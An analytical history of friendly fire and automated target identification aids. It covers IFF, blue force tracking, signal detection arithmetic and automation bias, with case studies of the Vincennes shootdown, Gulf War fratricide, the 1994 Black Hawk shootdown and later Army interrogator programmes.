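# Friendly fire and the reliability of automated target identification aids

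## Combat identification and the errors of its aids

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is the killing or wounding of one's own or allied forces, or the destruction of their equipment, by people trying to engage an enemy. Under the US Army definition quoted in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008), the shooter must intend to kill the enemy or destroy his equipment, and the harm to friendly troops must be unforeseen. The term therefore excludes deliberate attacks on comrades and rifles that go off by accident. In most of the remaining cases, the weapon worked but someone was wrong about the target.

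The rate of friendly fire depends on which deaths it is measured against. In *Avoiding Fratricide*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1993) attributed 24% of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire, or 35 of 148. Measured against the 20,000 or more enemy dead, those 35 deaths give a rate well below 1%. The Office, then a research agency of the US Congress, preferred the first measure for a war whose outcome was hardly in doubt, because the main uncertainty in such a war is how many troops the winning side will lose. It did not think friendly fire in the Gulf was worse in absolute terms than in earlier wars. Total American losses were small, and some errors had become easier to identify because only US tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace on whatever they hit. For the two world wars, Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues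 on Combat Identification Judgments*, cite estimates of 10 to 15% of Allied casualties but warn that little reliable evidence exists.

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, enemy or neutral, accurately enough and soon enough to decide whether to fire. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) likewise requires the characterization of the object to be "sufficient to support an engagement decision". An identification aid is any device or software that gives a person a label for a target, or evidence for a label.

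### One engagement, step by step

A tank crew at night can go through four steps in a few seconds: detection, classification, identification and the decision whether to fire. In detection, the gunner sees a pale blob in the thermal sight, which shows heat. The blob could still be a large warm rock. The crew then classifies it as a rock or a vehicle, as wheeled or tracked, and as a personnel carrier or a tank. Identification means determining which side the tank is on. Its shape may not settle this, because a foreign-built tank may belong to an ally. Finally, the commander decides whether to fire, and may choose not to even when the target is certainly an enemy, because it is out of range or matters less than a closer one.

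An aid can help at any of these steps. Before the blob appears, a map of friendly positions shows the commander whether friendly forces should be in that direction. During classification, recognition software can label the shape. At identification, the crew can send a coded radio question and wait for an answer. An air-defence crew follows the same steps with a radar echo instead of a blob. Its system keeps a track for each echo, which records the object's position, motion and current identity, and software may propose that identity based on how the object flies.

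In almost all the incidents that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed, people made a deliberate but mistaken decision, and correct information at any one step could have prevented the incident. Very few incidents came from mechanical malfunction alone. The Office cites a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide disappeared when the forces knew everyone's position perfectly, and also when they could identify every target perfectly. The maker of a map system and the maker of a radio interrogator could therefore each truthfully claim to prevent 75% of incidents, but the two figures cannot be added together.

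Rules of engagement, the orders that set when a force may fire, also set how to treat an object nobody can identify. Navy fighters defending a carrier in wartime presume an approaching aircraft hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least harmless, because a single attacker that gets through can do enormous damage. Interceptors that cover a wide area, with more layers of defence behind them, presume an unknown aircraft friendly, since an enemy they miss will still face the next layer. Tank crews tend to presume an unknown vehicle hostile, because they are protecting themselves and whoever shoots first in a tank duel has a large advantage.

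### Four kinds of aid

In an IFF (identification friend or foe) system, an interrogator sends a coded burst of radio pulses towards an object, using an antenna that points the same way as the radar's. A transponder on a friendly aircraft recognises the code and replies in all directions, and the operator can tell from the direction of the interrogator's beam which aircraft answered. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a companion chapter from the same Office, describes the American standard of the time, the Mark XII, which sends questions at 1.03 gigahertz and receives replies at 1.09. In the ordinary modes, the gap between two pulses determines the question, and the reply has twelve slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 possible replies. Civilian air traffic control uses the same format. Mode 4, the military addition, encrypts the question, and a transponder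 ignores any question that fails its cipher check.

IFF detects only an object's reply, so it typically fails when no valid reply comes back. The interrogator then reports "unknown", which does not mean "enemy". The object may be an enemy, a neutral, a friend whose transponder has broken, or an ally who never had a compatible set. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Several pilots told the Office that they did this in Vietnam on entering enemy airspace, because they feared that a query, even a friendly one, would trigger a reply and reveal them.

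IFF identifies only friends that carry working equipment. Congress's auditors at GAO complained in *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) that the systems the Army and Navy were then developing could cost more than $4 billion and would still identify only friends with compatible sets. Such a system is worthwhile only when nearly every vehicle or aircraft in the theatre has a set, so equipping only part of the force is poor value. The armed forces have relied on IFF all the same. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a tactics manual for the four US services, treats Mode 4 as the primary means of identifying friends. It also gives commanders procedures for when Mode 4 does not work normally, including changes to the rules of engagement and to the zones in which weapons may fire.

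Blue force tracking ("blue" is military shorthand for friendly) collects the positions that friendly units report by transmitter and sends out a combined map. The shooter checks his aim point against this map, but the system senses nothing about the target itself. The typical failure is a position that is stale or wrong. DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, a US military news report, points out that such systems depend on periodic updates and that vehicles move between them. A column at 40 km/h covers about 670 metres in a minute. An error in the reported position does the same harm even without a delay. In the Second World War, artillery fire often went astray because a forward observer had placed the target correctly relative to himself but misreported his own position. A friendly unit without a transmitter does not appear on the map, so the ground it occupies looks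 the same as ground with no friendly units on it.

The third kind of aid is rule-based classification, which labels a track by the object's speed, height and course, and by whether it keeps to the corridors reserved for friendly aircraft. A battery of Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile, sorts its tracks into several grades of friend, plus unknown and hostile. People used such rules before software applied them. Commanders have long barred their own aircraft from strips of sky so that missile crews could treat anything inside as hostile, and crews have long presumed that an aircraft in formation with a known enemy is an enemy too ("guilt by association").

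Rules about behaviour typically fail when a friend fits an enemy profile, because friends who are lost, damaged or in a hurry often don't behave as friends should. *Avoiding Fratricide* gives the example of a friendly fighter in hot pursuit of an enemy, which the association rule would identify as hostile. It also describes a real case from the Gulf War, involving no software, in which American troops mistook some lost US personnel carriers for Iraqi ones because the vehicles were cutting across the general direction of advance. The troops were applying a sensible rule, and the carriers did break it.

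Automatic target recognition software compares an image, or another signature such as a radar echo, heat pattern or sound, with stored examples or with features it has learned from examples, and labels the object according to the nearest match. It needs no reply or report from the object. It typically fails on scenes unlike those the developers used to build it, and such failures are hard to avoid. For example, a radar with very short pulses can pick out the separate reflecting surfaces of an aircraft, but the pattern from the side looks nothing like the pattern from the front, so the developers need a catalogue of every potentially hostile aircraft from every angle. Viewing angle also causes trouble for human observers. The Soviet Su-27 fighter resembles the US Navy's F-14 when seen head-on or from behind, and its front resembles an F-16 from certain other angles.

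A second difficulty is that the software can identify a weapon's type correctly without showing which side it belongs to. During the Cold War, the type was enough to establish allegiance, since NATO and Warsaw Pact forces used different weapons. In the Gulf War, however, the Syrians, who were allies, drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, and the Iraqis flew some of the same French aircraft as the French. A crew correctly told that a target is a T-72 tank may therefore still not know whether it is an enemy. Recognizing a target's type can give positive evidence that it is an enemy, which IFF cannot, but only when the two sides use different equipment.

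### The two errors and the criterion

An aid, or the person using it, can mistake a friend for an enemy or an enemy for a friend. The first error leads to fratricide, and the second lets through an enemy who may kill just as many of one's own side. Neutrals count as friends here because nobody should shoot them either.

Signal detection theory separates two things that determine how often each error occurs. Suppose every target produces some amount of evidence that it is an enemy. Enemies produce more on average, but the evidence varies, so the two groups form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity is how far apart the curves lie. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the person or aid requires before saying "enemy". Bryant and Smith give the usual formula for sensitivity:

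d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of enemies labeled "enemy", F is the share of friends labeled "enemy", and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell enemies from friends.

An aid that labels 95% of enemies and 2% of friends "enemy" has a sensitivity, d′, of 1.645 − (−2.054), or about 3.70. If the criterion is loosened until the aid detects 99% of enemies, d′ does not change, so z(F) also rises, and the aid labels 8.5% of friends "enemy". If the criterion is tightened until only 0.2% of friends get that label, the aid detects just 79% of enemies. Moving the criterion to lower one error always raises the other. Lowering both requires raising d′, with a better sensor or another source of evidence.

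People fall well short of a d′ of 3.70 in some tasks. In Bryant and Smith's experiment, 30 volunteers played an infantryman in a modified video game and tried to shoot only the enemies among figures that appeared one at a time. The two sides differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and pausing. In some rounds, two of the ten friends or two of the ten enemies had one feature from the other side. The volunteers shot more than 80% of the enemies in every round, but also 15 to 25% of the friends. Someone who shoots 85% of enemies and 20% of friends has a d′ of about 1.9. The volunteers had nothing at stake, so these rates can't be used to estimate those in combat, but they show how much room an aid might have to help.

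In combat, a shooter's criterion for treating a target as hostile depends heavily on fear. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a Defense Department diagram that plots the shooter's confidence that the target is an enemy against his sense of danger. In the diagram, a shooter who feels safe waits until he is nearly certain. As his sense of danger grows, he fires on weaker evidence, and in the extreme case he holds fire only if he has strong evidence that the target is a friend. Recent experience also shifts the criterion. In training exercises, air-defence gunners who had just come under simulated air attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, though nobody had taught them to.

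Commanders can also change the threshold for firing by order. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews were under a permanent order to hold fire against aircraft. They shot down no friendly aircraft, despite numerous violations of the Army's air-defence areas, but they also contributed essentially nothing to the defence against aircraft. This did little harm because the other side barely flew. Against a serious enemy air force, the same order would let bombers through. The Office notes more generally that strict enough measures against fratricide can raise a force's total losses.

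### What an "enemy" label is worth

The figures of 95% and 2% describe what the aid does with a target whose identity somebody already knows. The crew has the opposite problem. They have the label and want to know the identity. The quantity they need is the predictive value, the share of targets with a given label that truly deserve it. For the label "enemy" it is

predictive value = (H × enemies) ÷ (H × enemies + F × friends)

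With 100 enemies and 100 friends in the sky, the aid labels 95 enemies and 2 friends "enemy", so its predictive value is 95 ÷ 97, or 98%. With 100 enemies and 10,000 friends, and the same error rates, the aid still labels 95 enemies correctly but also labels 200 friends (2% of 10,000) "enemy". Its predictive value falls to 95 ÷ 295, or 32%, which means about two out of three "enemy" labels are wrong.

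The usual way of scoring an aid, by the share of all its labels that are correct, hides this. The aid scores 96.5% when friends and enemies are equal in number and 98% when friends outnumber enemies by 100 to one, so it appears to improve. A statement that an aid is "98% reliable" is therefore close to useless without the label and the mix of targets to which it applies.

A stricter criterion can recover some of the lost predictive value. The table shows the same aid at different criteria, with d′ held at 3.70 under an assumption of two bell curves of equal width.

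| Enemies labelled "enemy" | Friends labelled "enemy" | Predictive value, 1 friend per enemy | Predictive value, 100 friends per enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.5% | 92% | 10% |
| 95% | 2% | 98% | 32% |
| 79% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 80% |
| 56% | 0.02% | over 99.9% | 97% |

When most aircraft are friendly, this aid's "enemy" label is trustworthy only if the aid misses nearly half the enemies. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a missed enemy can do, which again differs between the carrier and the wide area.

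Ratios of 100 to one are plausible. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* had made the argument in words ten years earlier: where the United States has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so its failure to answer an IFF query will probably not justify firing.

### The person who reads the label

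How an operator responds to an aid's label depends on what else the operator knows. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness and usually divide it into three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and anticipating what it will do next. An air-defence operator may perceive a descending track, fail to understand that it is an aircraft returning home, and so anticipate an attack. The military literature often uses "situational awareness" more narrowly, to mean knowledge of where friendly and enemy units are. This narrower use makes it easy to confuse what a screen displays with what its operator knows, since the screen can show every friendly position correctly while the operator is attending to something else.

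Three more terms describe how people go wrong with aids. Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not. Disuse is ignoring an aid when one should rely on it. Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence.

As the arithmetic above shows, how far a crew should trust an "enemy" label depends on the ratio of friends to enemies. When the numbers are equal, the label is right 98 times in 100, and a crew that disregards it without good reason is guilty of disuse. When there are 100 friends to each enemy, a target labeled "enemy" by the same aid is more likely a friend, so firing on the label alone is misuse. A crew that learned to trust the aid in the first setting can kill friends in the second, even if the screen looks the same. To avoid this, the crew would have to know the ratio, which they may not in the opening days of a war.

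Expectation makes combat identification harder. Greitzer and Andrews describe a pilot who has heard that only the enemy is north of a certain river and may fire too soon at the first thing he sees there. They also review research on stress, which tends to narrow people's attention to the main task and make them miss peripheral cues. In a footnote, they add that over-reliance on technology should be counted among the causes of fratricide. They do not test how these effects combine with the use of an identification aid, but a frightened crew would probably rely on a single prominent label more than a calm crew would.

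Checking a label against other evidence is a safeguard only if that evidence is independent. If the software called a track hostile because of its speed and course, an operator who finds the same speed and course alarming has learned nothing new. An IFF reply or a report from a headquarters that has followed the aircraft since take-off would be new evidence, but both take time and a working link. In the early 1990s, Patriot batteries could not establish on their own that an aircraft was hostile and depended on higher headquarters to do so. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that in a large battle the traffic could saturate the data networks and delay the answer.

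## 1988–1994: Misidentification in the Gulf and over Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, military writers commonly put friendly fire at about 2% of casualties, and many dismissed it as minor. In *Amicicide*, a historical survey for the US Army's staff college, Shrader (1982) estimated the share at "perhaps less than 2 percent" and thought it statistically insignificant.

Shrader admitted that he had very little evidence. No Army casualty system had made adequate provision for recording friendly fire, so he looked for official categories that might contain it. The Korean War statistics listed 112 of 18,498 battle deaths, or 0.6%, under "accidents in the use of own weapons". The Southeast Asia statistics listed 2.9% of hostile deaths under "misadventure". For the First World War he had only a French general's claim, made in a polemic against his own high command, that French artillery had caused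 75,000 French casualties, about 1.5% of the total. Shrader called it "pure conjecture" whether the Korean figures measured friendly fire at all, but the 2% figure still became close to a rule of thumb.

Commanders had reasons not to report such incidents, including protecting their unit's reputation or the honours due to the dead, and often nobody knew who had fired. Occasionally there was physical evidence. After night fighting off Guadalcanal in the Second World War, the crew of the American cruiser *Atlanta* found nineteen hits from shells loaded with green dye. Each ship used its own colour so that gunners could tell their splashes apart, and the *San Francisco*, another American cruiser, used green.

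That example comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), the full report to which *Avoiding Fratricide* belongs. *Who Goes There* compared the 2% figure with a few surveys in which doctors or Army teams recorded the cause of each casualty in particular units. The table gives the surveys' results under the Army's narrower definition of fratricide, with the Gulf War for comparison.

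| Survey | Casualties | Friendly-fire share of deaths | Friendly-fire share of all casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 12% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only, 1944 | 91 | 24% | – |
| Vietnam, 1967–69, four weapon types | 5,993 | 10% | 11% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 24% | 17% |

These surveys are much better evidence than Shrader's categories, because investigators tried to establish what had hit each person. The Vietnam figure is probably too low, since it counts only wounds from four kinds of weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands. The 2% figure is clearly wrong for the units surveyed. The Office also suggested that 15 to 20% may be the norm, which is harder to accept because all the earlier surveys come from the Pacific and Southeast Asia, much of it jungle where troops could go for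 long periods without knowing their own position. None covers the tank battles or massed artillery of the European fronts.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. This was a failure of combat identification, though not fratricide, since the victims were civilians. *Vincennes* had some of the best sensors afloat and carried Aegis, a system that combines long-range radar, computers and large displays.

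USS Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Iranian F-14 fighters had recently moved there. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide what it was.

Two accounts let readers compare the recorded data with what the crew believed. One is the review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The other is a critical U.S. Naval Institute article that draws on interviews with the captain of a nearby frigate.

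| | Recorded data | The crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, in a series for commercial flights | A Mode II reply as well, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, above 13,000 feet at the time of firing | Descending towards the ship |
| Position | Inside an air corridor 20 miles wide, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Off the line that airliners normally kept to |
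| Type | No information | F-14 |

Airliners and military aircraft both use transponder Mode III, while Mode II is military. The operator who questioned the airliner had first set his console to accept replies from around the Bandar Abbas airfield. This setting, the range gate, did not follow the aircraft as it flew away, so he had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far. Crowe thought the console might have picked up a Mode II reply from another aircraft, in which case the reply was genuine but the operator attached it to the wrong track.

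The altitude error is harder to explain, because later analysis of the recordings found that the sensors had collected accurate data. Captain Rogers received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began to report that it was descending, and Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. Three other members of the team supported the coordinator's belief, though Crowe could not tell whether they had reached it independently. The large display did not show whether a track was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended that the Navy look into adding this information.

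The crew's errors also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially announced that the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 mph. The investigation found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying at 400 to 475 mph.

Crowe doubted that the F-14 label changed the outcome. Without it, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought the captain would have had to treat it the same way. On this view, the decisive step came before anyone looked at a transponder code, when the ship adopted a rule that treated the aircraft as hostile unless there was positive evidence that it was innocent. Crowe also pointed out that a Mode III reply was weak evidence of innocence, since an attacker could send one as camouflage.

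Events aboard the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, make his argument less convincing. A data link gave her crew nearly the same picture. Her captain, David Carlson, heard the F-14 label and still judged the aircraft no threat, because it was slow and climbing, it emitted no radar signals, and he knew of no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship. Carlson gave this account after the aircraft was known to be an airliner, and his ship had not been in a gun battle with the aircraft coming almost overhead. But his account suggests that flight behaviour could have outweighed the label if someone had read it correctly. He did not challenge Rogers because, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, he supposed that an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something he didn't. His specialists recognized the commercial code at almost the moment *Vincennes* fired.

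As the findings of the Navy's inquiry leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that it blamed the operators and not Aegis. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, however, the Pentagon planned both psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, and it disciplined nobody. Crowe defended the system by saying that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. That limitation still matters for the Aegis ships that fought in the Red Sea in the 2020s.

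### Thirty-five deaths in the Gulf War

The Gulf War turned friendly fire into a political problem for the US Army. Friendly fire killed 35 Americans, about 24% of US combat deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment gives total combat deaths as 148 in its text and 146 in its table of surveys, but the share rounds to 24% either way. DVIDS reports a lower figure of 17%, which includes the wounded as well as the dead.

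The Defense Department's list, which the Office reproduces, contains 28 incidents. Fire from the ground killed 24 of the 35 and attacks from the air killed 11. Nineteen died on 26 and 27 February, when armoured units were moving fast, often at night or in rain and smoke. Not all of these deaths involved mistaken identity. Seven Marines died when a Maverick missile malfunctioned and hit their vehicle, and a soldier died when an artillery round burst too early. Without those eight, the friendly-fire share of deaths falls to about 18%.

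GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) reconstructed in detail the death of Corporal Douglas Lance Fielder on 27 February. Fielder was one of five engineers waiting in the desert near Umm Hajul with a broken-down ammunition carrier and two other vehicles. Their lieutenant had reported their position to their battalion and brigade. The vehicles carried the inverted "V" that marked friendly forces. The carrier also had a light to identify it when it moved at night, but the light was off because the carrier was not moving.

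At about 2.30 a.m., part of the 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment crossed the boundary between its own corps and the engineers' corps. Its orders forbade it to fire beyond that boundary, or to fire at all unless fired upon. Its commanders had not made sure where they or their troops were. A troop commander, Captain Bodo Friesen, mistook the engineers for Iraqis and, by his account, ordered warning shots aimed away from them. The engineers saw no warning shots and said the first rounds came straight at them. Friesen's driver and gunner then reported return fire, which the engineers and other soldiers in the squadron dispute. His tank and two Bradley armoured vehicles opened fire and wounded a sergeant.

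Friesen called a ceasefire and thought he had the situation under control. The squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel John Daly, then drove into the area and, without asking Friesen for an assessment, ordered his gunner to fire at a target nobody had confirmed. That burst killed Fielder. GAO estimated that 7 minutes and 15 seconds had passed since the first shots. Some of the squadron's soldiers, including crew members in Daly's vehicle, had recognized American vehicles before he gave the order.

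An IFF set might have saved Fielder, but only if the Army had fitted one to an ammunition carrier far behind the front. A map shared across the corps boundary or a question to Friesen over the radio might also have saved Fielder. The Army's two initial inquiries found that everyone had acted reasonably, but GAO found that the evidence did not support their conclusions. The first inquiry had overlooked an audio recording of the incident. GAO also found that officers and men had received awards for heroism based on statements about enemy fire.

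Sensors sometimes corrected a mistaken belief about where friendly vehicles were. In another Gulf incident, an American tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving the same way. Radio reports had indicated that all friendly vehicles were behind the unit. A gunner noticed in his thermal sight that the two vehicles had hot wheels, which was characteristic of American infantry fighting vehicles, and he called out to hold fire before the unit shot at what turned out to be lost scouts.

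### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The F-15s were enforcing a no-fly zone under Operation Provide Comfort, which protected the Kurds. Fighters were supposed to enter the zone before any other aircraft each day and check it for hostile aircraft. The helicopters were already there, carrying Kurdish representatives and officers from four countries. An AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other aircraft, was controlling the mission.

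The F-15 pilots detected the helicopters on radar and, by their account, tried to identify them electronically without success. The president of the Air Force investigation board concluded that the F-15s received no reply because the Black Hawks were using the wrong IFF code for the zone. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) calls that conclusion erroneous. A later Air Force analysis used the pilots' testimony about their interrogator settings and indicated that in certain interrogation sequences they should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters used. The analysis could not establish why they received none. The helicopters were using the wrong code, but that does not explain the missing reply, and neither an equipment fault nor a mistaken recollection of the settings can be ruled out.

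Without a reply, the helicopters remained unidentified. The rules required a visual check, and each pilot made a single pass. GAO found that they flew at speeds, heights and distances at which they were unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters that Iraq flew. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not tell him. The lead pilot may have taken this silence as confirmation.

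The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not mention them when the F-15 pilots twice reported that electronic identification had failed. An officer aboard the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, had authority to stop the engagement. The board quoted a commander's testimony that the officer had no such authority, but GAO found that testimony inaccurate. The F-15 pilots were required to report unidentified aircraft to this officer and did not. Operation officials had repeated the rule orally only a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept.

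Unlike Rogers, these pilots were not pressed for time. Operation officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat to the fighters or to the aircraft following them, and that the airspace rules existed to slow such encounters down. One official suggested that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots may have contributed to a rush to shoot. The board described a longer chain of causes, beginning with unclear guidance from the task force and its failure to integrate Army helicopters with Air Force operations. Within a day, commanders had added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule that aircrews received, a simple fix that would have worked even if the IFF failed.

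### Why the remedy became an electronic one

In all three cases, the shooter's side had better information than the shooter used. *Vincennes* was recording that the airliner was climbing, soldiers in Daly's vehicle had recognized American equipment, and the AWACS crew knew about the helicopters. This suggests that communication needed at least as much attention as identification. Older data also support this. The Army attributed 45% of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam to poor coordination and 26% to misidentification.

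The Office of Technology Assessment also describes a RAND study that found 18 cases of fratricide in 83 mock battles at the Army's National Training Center in California, where lasers record who "shoots" whom. Knowing where a neighbouring friendly unit was would have prevented half of them, and knowing the positions of isolated friendly vehicles would have prevented another third. An IFF device was the only sure remedy in the remaining sixth, where friends and enemies were close together. Early results from a similar centre in Germany suggested that misidentification was a more important cause there, perhaps because nearby hills made it easier for crews to keep their bearings. Dividing the causes this way is partly arbitrary, because a disoriented gunner who fires on a friend has also failed to identify him.

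Identification equipment nevertheless attracted much of the attention after 1991, partly because of how the Gulf deaths occurred. An unusually high share of incidents involved tanks and other direct-fire weapons whose crews could see the target but misidentified it. Of the 35 dead, 28 were in vehicles, and a device is far easier to mount on a vehicle than on an infantryman. In the Second World War, by contrast, bombers caused the deadliest reported incidents, and artillery often hit troops its crews could not see. On 25 July 1944 American aircraft bombing ahead of an attack near Saint-Lô killed 111 of their own side, mostly through human error in poor visibility. An IFF set on the ground would have done little to stop bombs aimed at drifting dust.

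Army officers also blamed inadequate identification equipment. In *Task Force 1-41 Infantry*, a monograph on one unit's friendly-fire experience in the Gulf, Hillman (1993) argued that weapons had become more lethal at longer ranges without a matching improvement in the means of recognizing friends. The Army's near-term answer was the Battlefield Combat Identification System, a question-and-answer radio device for vehicles, which Larsen (1994) examined in *Fratricide*.

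The Office supported work on such devices but did not think they should displace all other measures. American tanks costing millions of dollars had no compasses, because a simple magnetic compass does not work inside a steel box, and the Army was only then fitting the tanks with radio navigation. Better navigation and communication would also help a unit to fight, whereas an IFF set does little except prevent fratricide. A new device would not necessarily have changed what its user did, either. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) found that human error was the primary cause of a separate Gulf incident in which an Apache helicopter's missiles killed two soldiers and wounded six.

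### Whether friendly fire has been rising

The belief that friendly fire was getting worse strengthened the case for new equipment. Greitzer and Andrews state that rates of fratricide are increasing, partly because weapons have become more accurate and lethal. However, the figures they cite fall from 21% of deaths in the Second World War to 17% of deaths and injuries combined in the Gulf. The two percentages are not directly comparable, so the fall is unreliable.

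A rising share doesn't require a rising number of mistakes. If F is the number of deaths from friendly fire and E the number from enemy fire,

friendly-fire share = F ÷ (F + E)

In the Gulf, friendly fire killed 35 Americans and the Iraqis killed 113, so friendly fire accounted for 24% of these deaths. Had the Iraqis killed ten times as many Americans while American forces made the same mistakes, the share would have been 35 ÷ 1,165, or 3%. The share was similarly low at the National Training Center, where friendly direct fire accounted for about 1% of the vehicles that visiting units lost, at least partly because the resident opposing force is very good and destroys so many of them.

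On one reading, the Gulf figure mainly reflects a weak enemy and better detection of errors that earlier armies would have missed. The older surveys fit this reading, since several found shares in the teens or above even against enemies who inflicted heavy losses. Some absolute numbers also fit it. On one day in August 1944, one British division in Normandy reported 40 attacks by friendly aircraft, more than the 28 friendly-fire incidents of every kind on the American list for the whole Gulf War.

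The other reading is that modern combat makes each encounter between friendly forces more dangerous. Crews have less time and fire from farther away, and the first shot often destroys the target, so nobody can correct the mistake after a near miss. The Office of Technology Assessment took these trends seriously, but it also noted that better navigation and more accurate weapons tend to reduce the danger. It counted no artillery fratricide in the Gulf apart from the faulty round, which it treated as an accident.

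The two readings are easier to separate if the number of deaths is broken into parts:

friendly-fire deaths = encounters × mistakes per encounter × deaths per mistake

An encounter here means an occasion when one friendly unit has another within range and could fire on it. Better weapons can raise deaths per mistake while better navigation lowers mistakes per encounter. To decide whether friendly fire is rising, researchers would need both of these rates and the number of encounters for several wars, under one definition and with equally good detection. They would also have to count the times when crews fired and missed or held fire at the last moment, and to separate tank fire from bombing and day from night. Casualty lists contain almost none of this. Instrumented exercises come closest because they record misses and the positions of both sides, but they don't reproduce the fear of being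 killed.

The evidence from these wars suggests that friendly fire caused a high share of American deaths in 1991 chiefly because the enemy killed so few Americans. The high share is therefore weak evidence that soldiers were making more mistakes. It was still a reason to spend money on prevention, because an army that expects to win quickly with few losses can expect friendly fire to cause a large share of them.

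## 1992–2003: Electronic interrogators and the first user experiments

During the Gulf War, American troops marked vehicles with infrared lights and heat-reflecting tape so that friendly gunners could recognize them. Kogler (2003) points out in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* that the markings also made the vehicles easier for the enemy to spot. After the war, the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed the Army to deal with fratricide by tank guns and other direct-fire weapons. The Army planned better infrared markings first, then satellite navigation, then an electronic interrogator for selected vehicles and helicopters. Unlike lights or tape, the transponder that answers an interrogator can stay silent until it receives a query.

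### The vehicle and soldier interrogators

The Army's interrogator for vehicles was the Battlefield Combat Identification System. It applied the question-and-answer principle of aircraft IFF to ground vehicles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS)*. When the gunner used his laser rangefinder on a target, an antenna aligned with his sight automatically sent an encrypted question. If a valid encrypted answer came back, he saw "friend" in his sight or heard a tone on the intercom. Otherwise the system reported "unknown", and the crew had to decide by its ordinary procedures.

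The system used a frequency of 38 gigahertz, compared with about 1 gigahertz for the aircraft IFF sets of the time. Its wavelength was therefore about 8 millimetres instead of 29 centimetres, which let a small antenna form a narrower beam. A narrower beam is useful on the ground, where friendly and enemy tanks can be close together. Tanks and fighting vehicles carried both an interrogator and a transponder, while vehicles that did not need to identify others carried only a transponder.

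The Army developed the Individual Combat Identification System for soldiers on foot. A laser on the rifle sent a coded signal, and a radio transponder on the other soldier's helmet sent back a reply. The shooter again learned only "friend" or "unknown".

Like aircraft IFF, the two systems could identify only friends. According to the Federation's page, positive identification of enemies would have been more valuable, but where that was not possible, protecting friends was the minimum goal.

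Kogler cites a 1998 estimate that the soldier system's hardware was nearly 99% reliable. He expected lower reliability in use, because combat might damage sets, batteries might run flat and some allies might have no set.

### What became of the programmes

By February 2000 the Army planned to start supplying the vehicle system to a division at Fort Hood, Texas, in fiscal year 2001. Cost was a persistent problem. GAO had warned in 1995 that the Army and Navy were analysing their needs separately and might have to fit two question-and-answer sets to the same equipment. In late March 2001 the DoD Inspector General published an audit of the vehicle system. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, the audit recommended against a third phase of limited production until the Army showed it could afford the programme.

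In December 2001, StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2001), a military news page, listed the vehicle system among 17 programmes that the Army had terminated to pay for its planned future force. The page cites no supporting document, but the U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2003) is largely consistent with it. The budget shows no development money for the vehicle system in fiscal years 2002 and 2003, $3.5 million in 2004 and nothing afterwards. The soldier system received $2.9 million in 2002 and $5.0 million in 2003, with nothing planned after that. The budget totals are $126.0 million for the vehicle system and $10.7 million for the soldier system.

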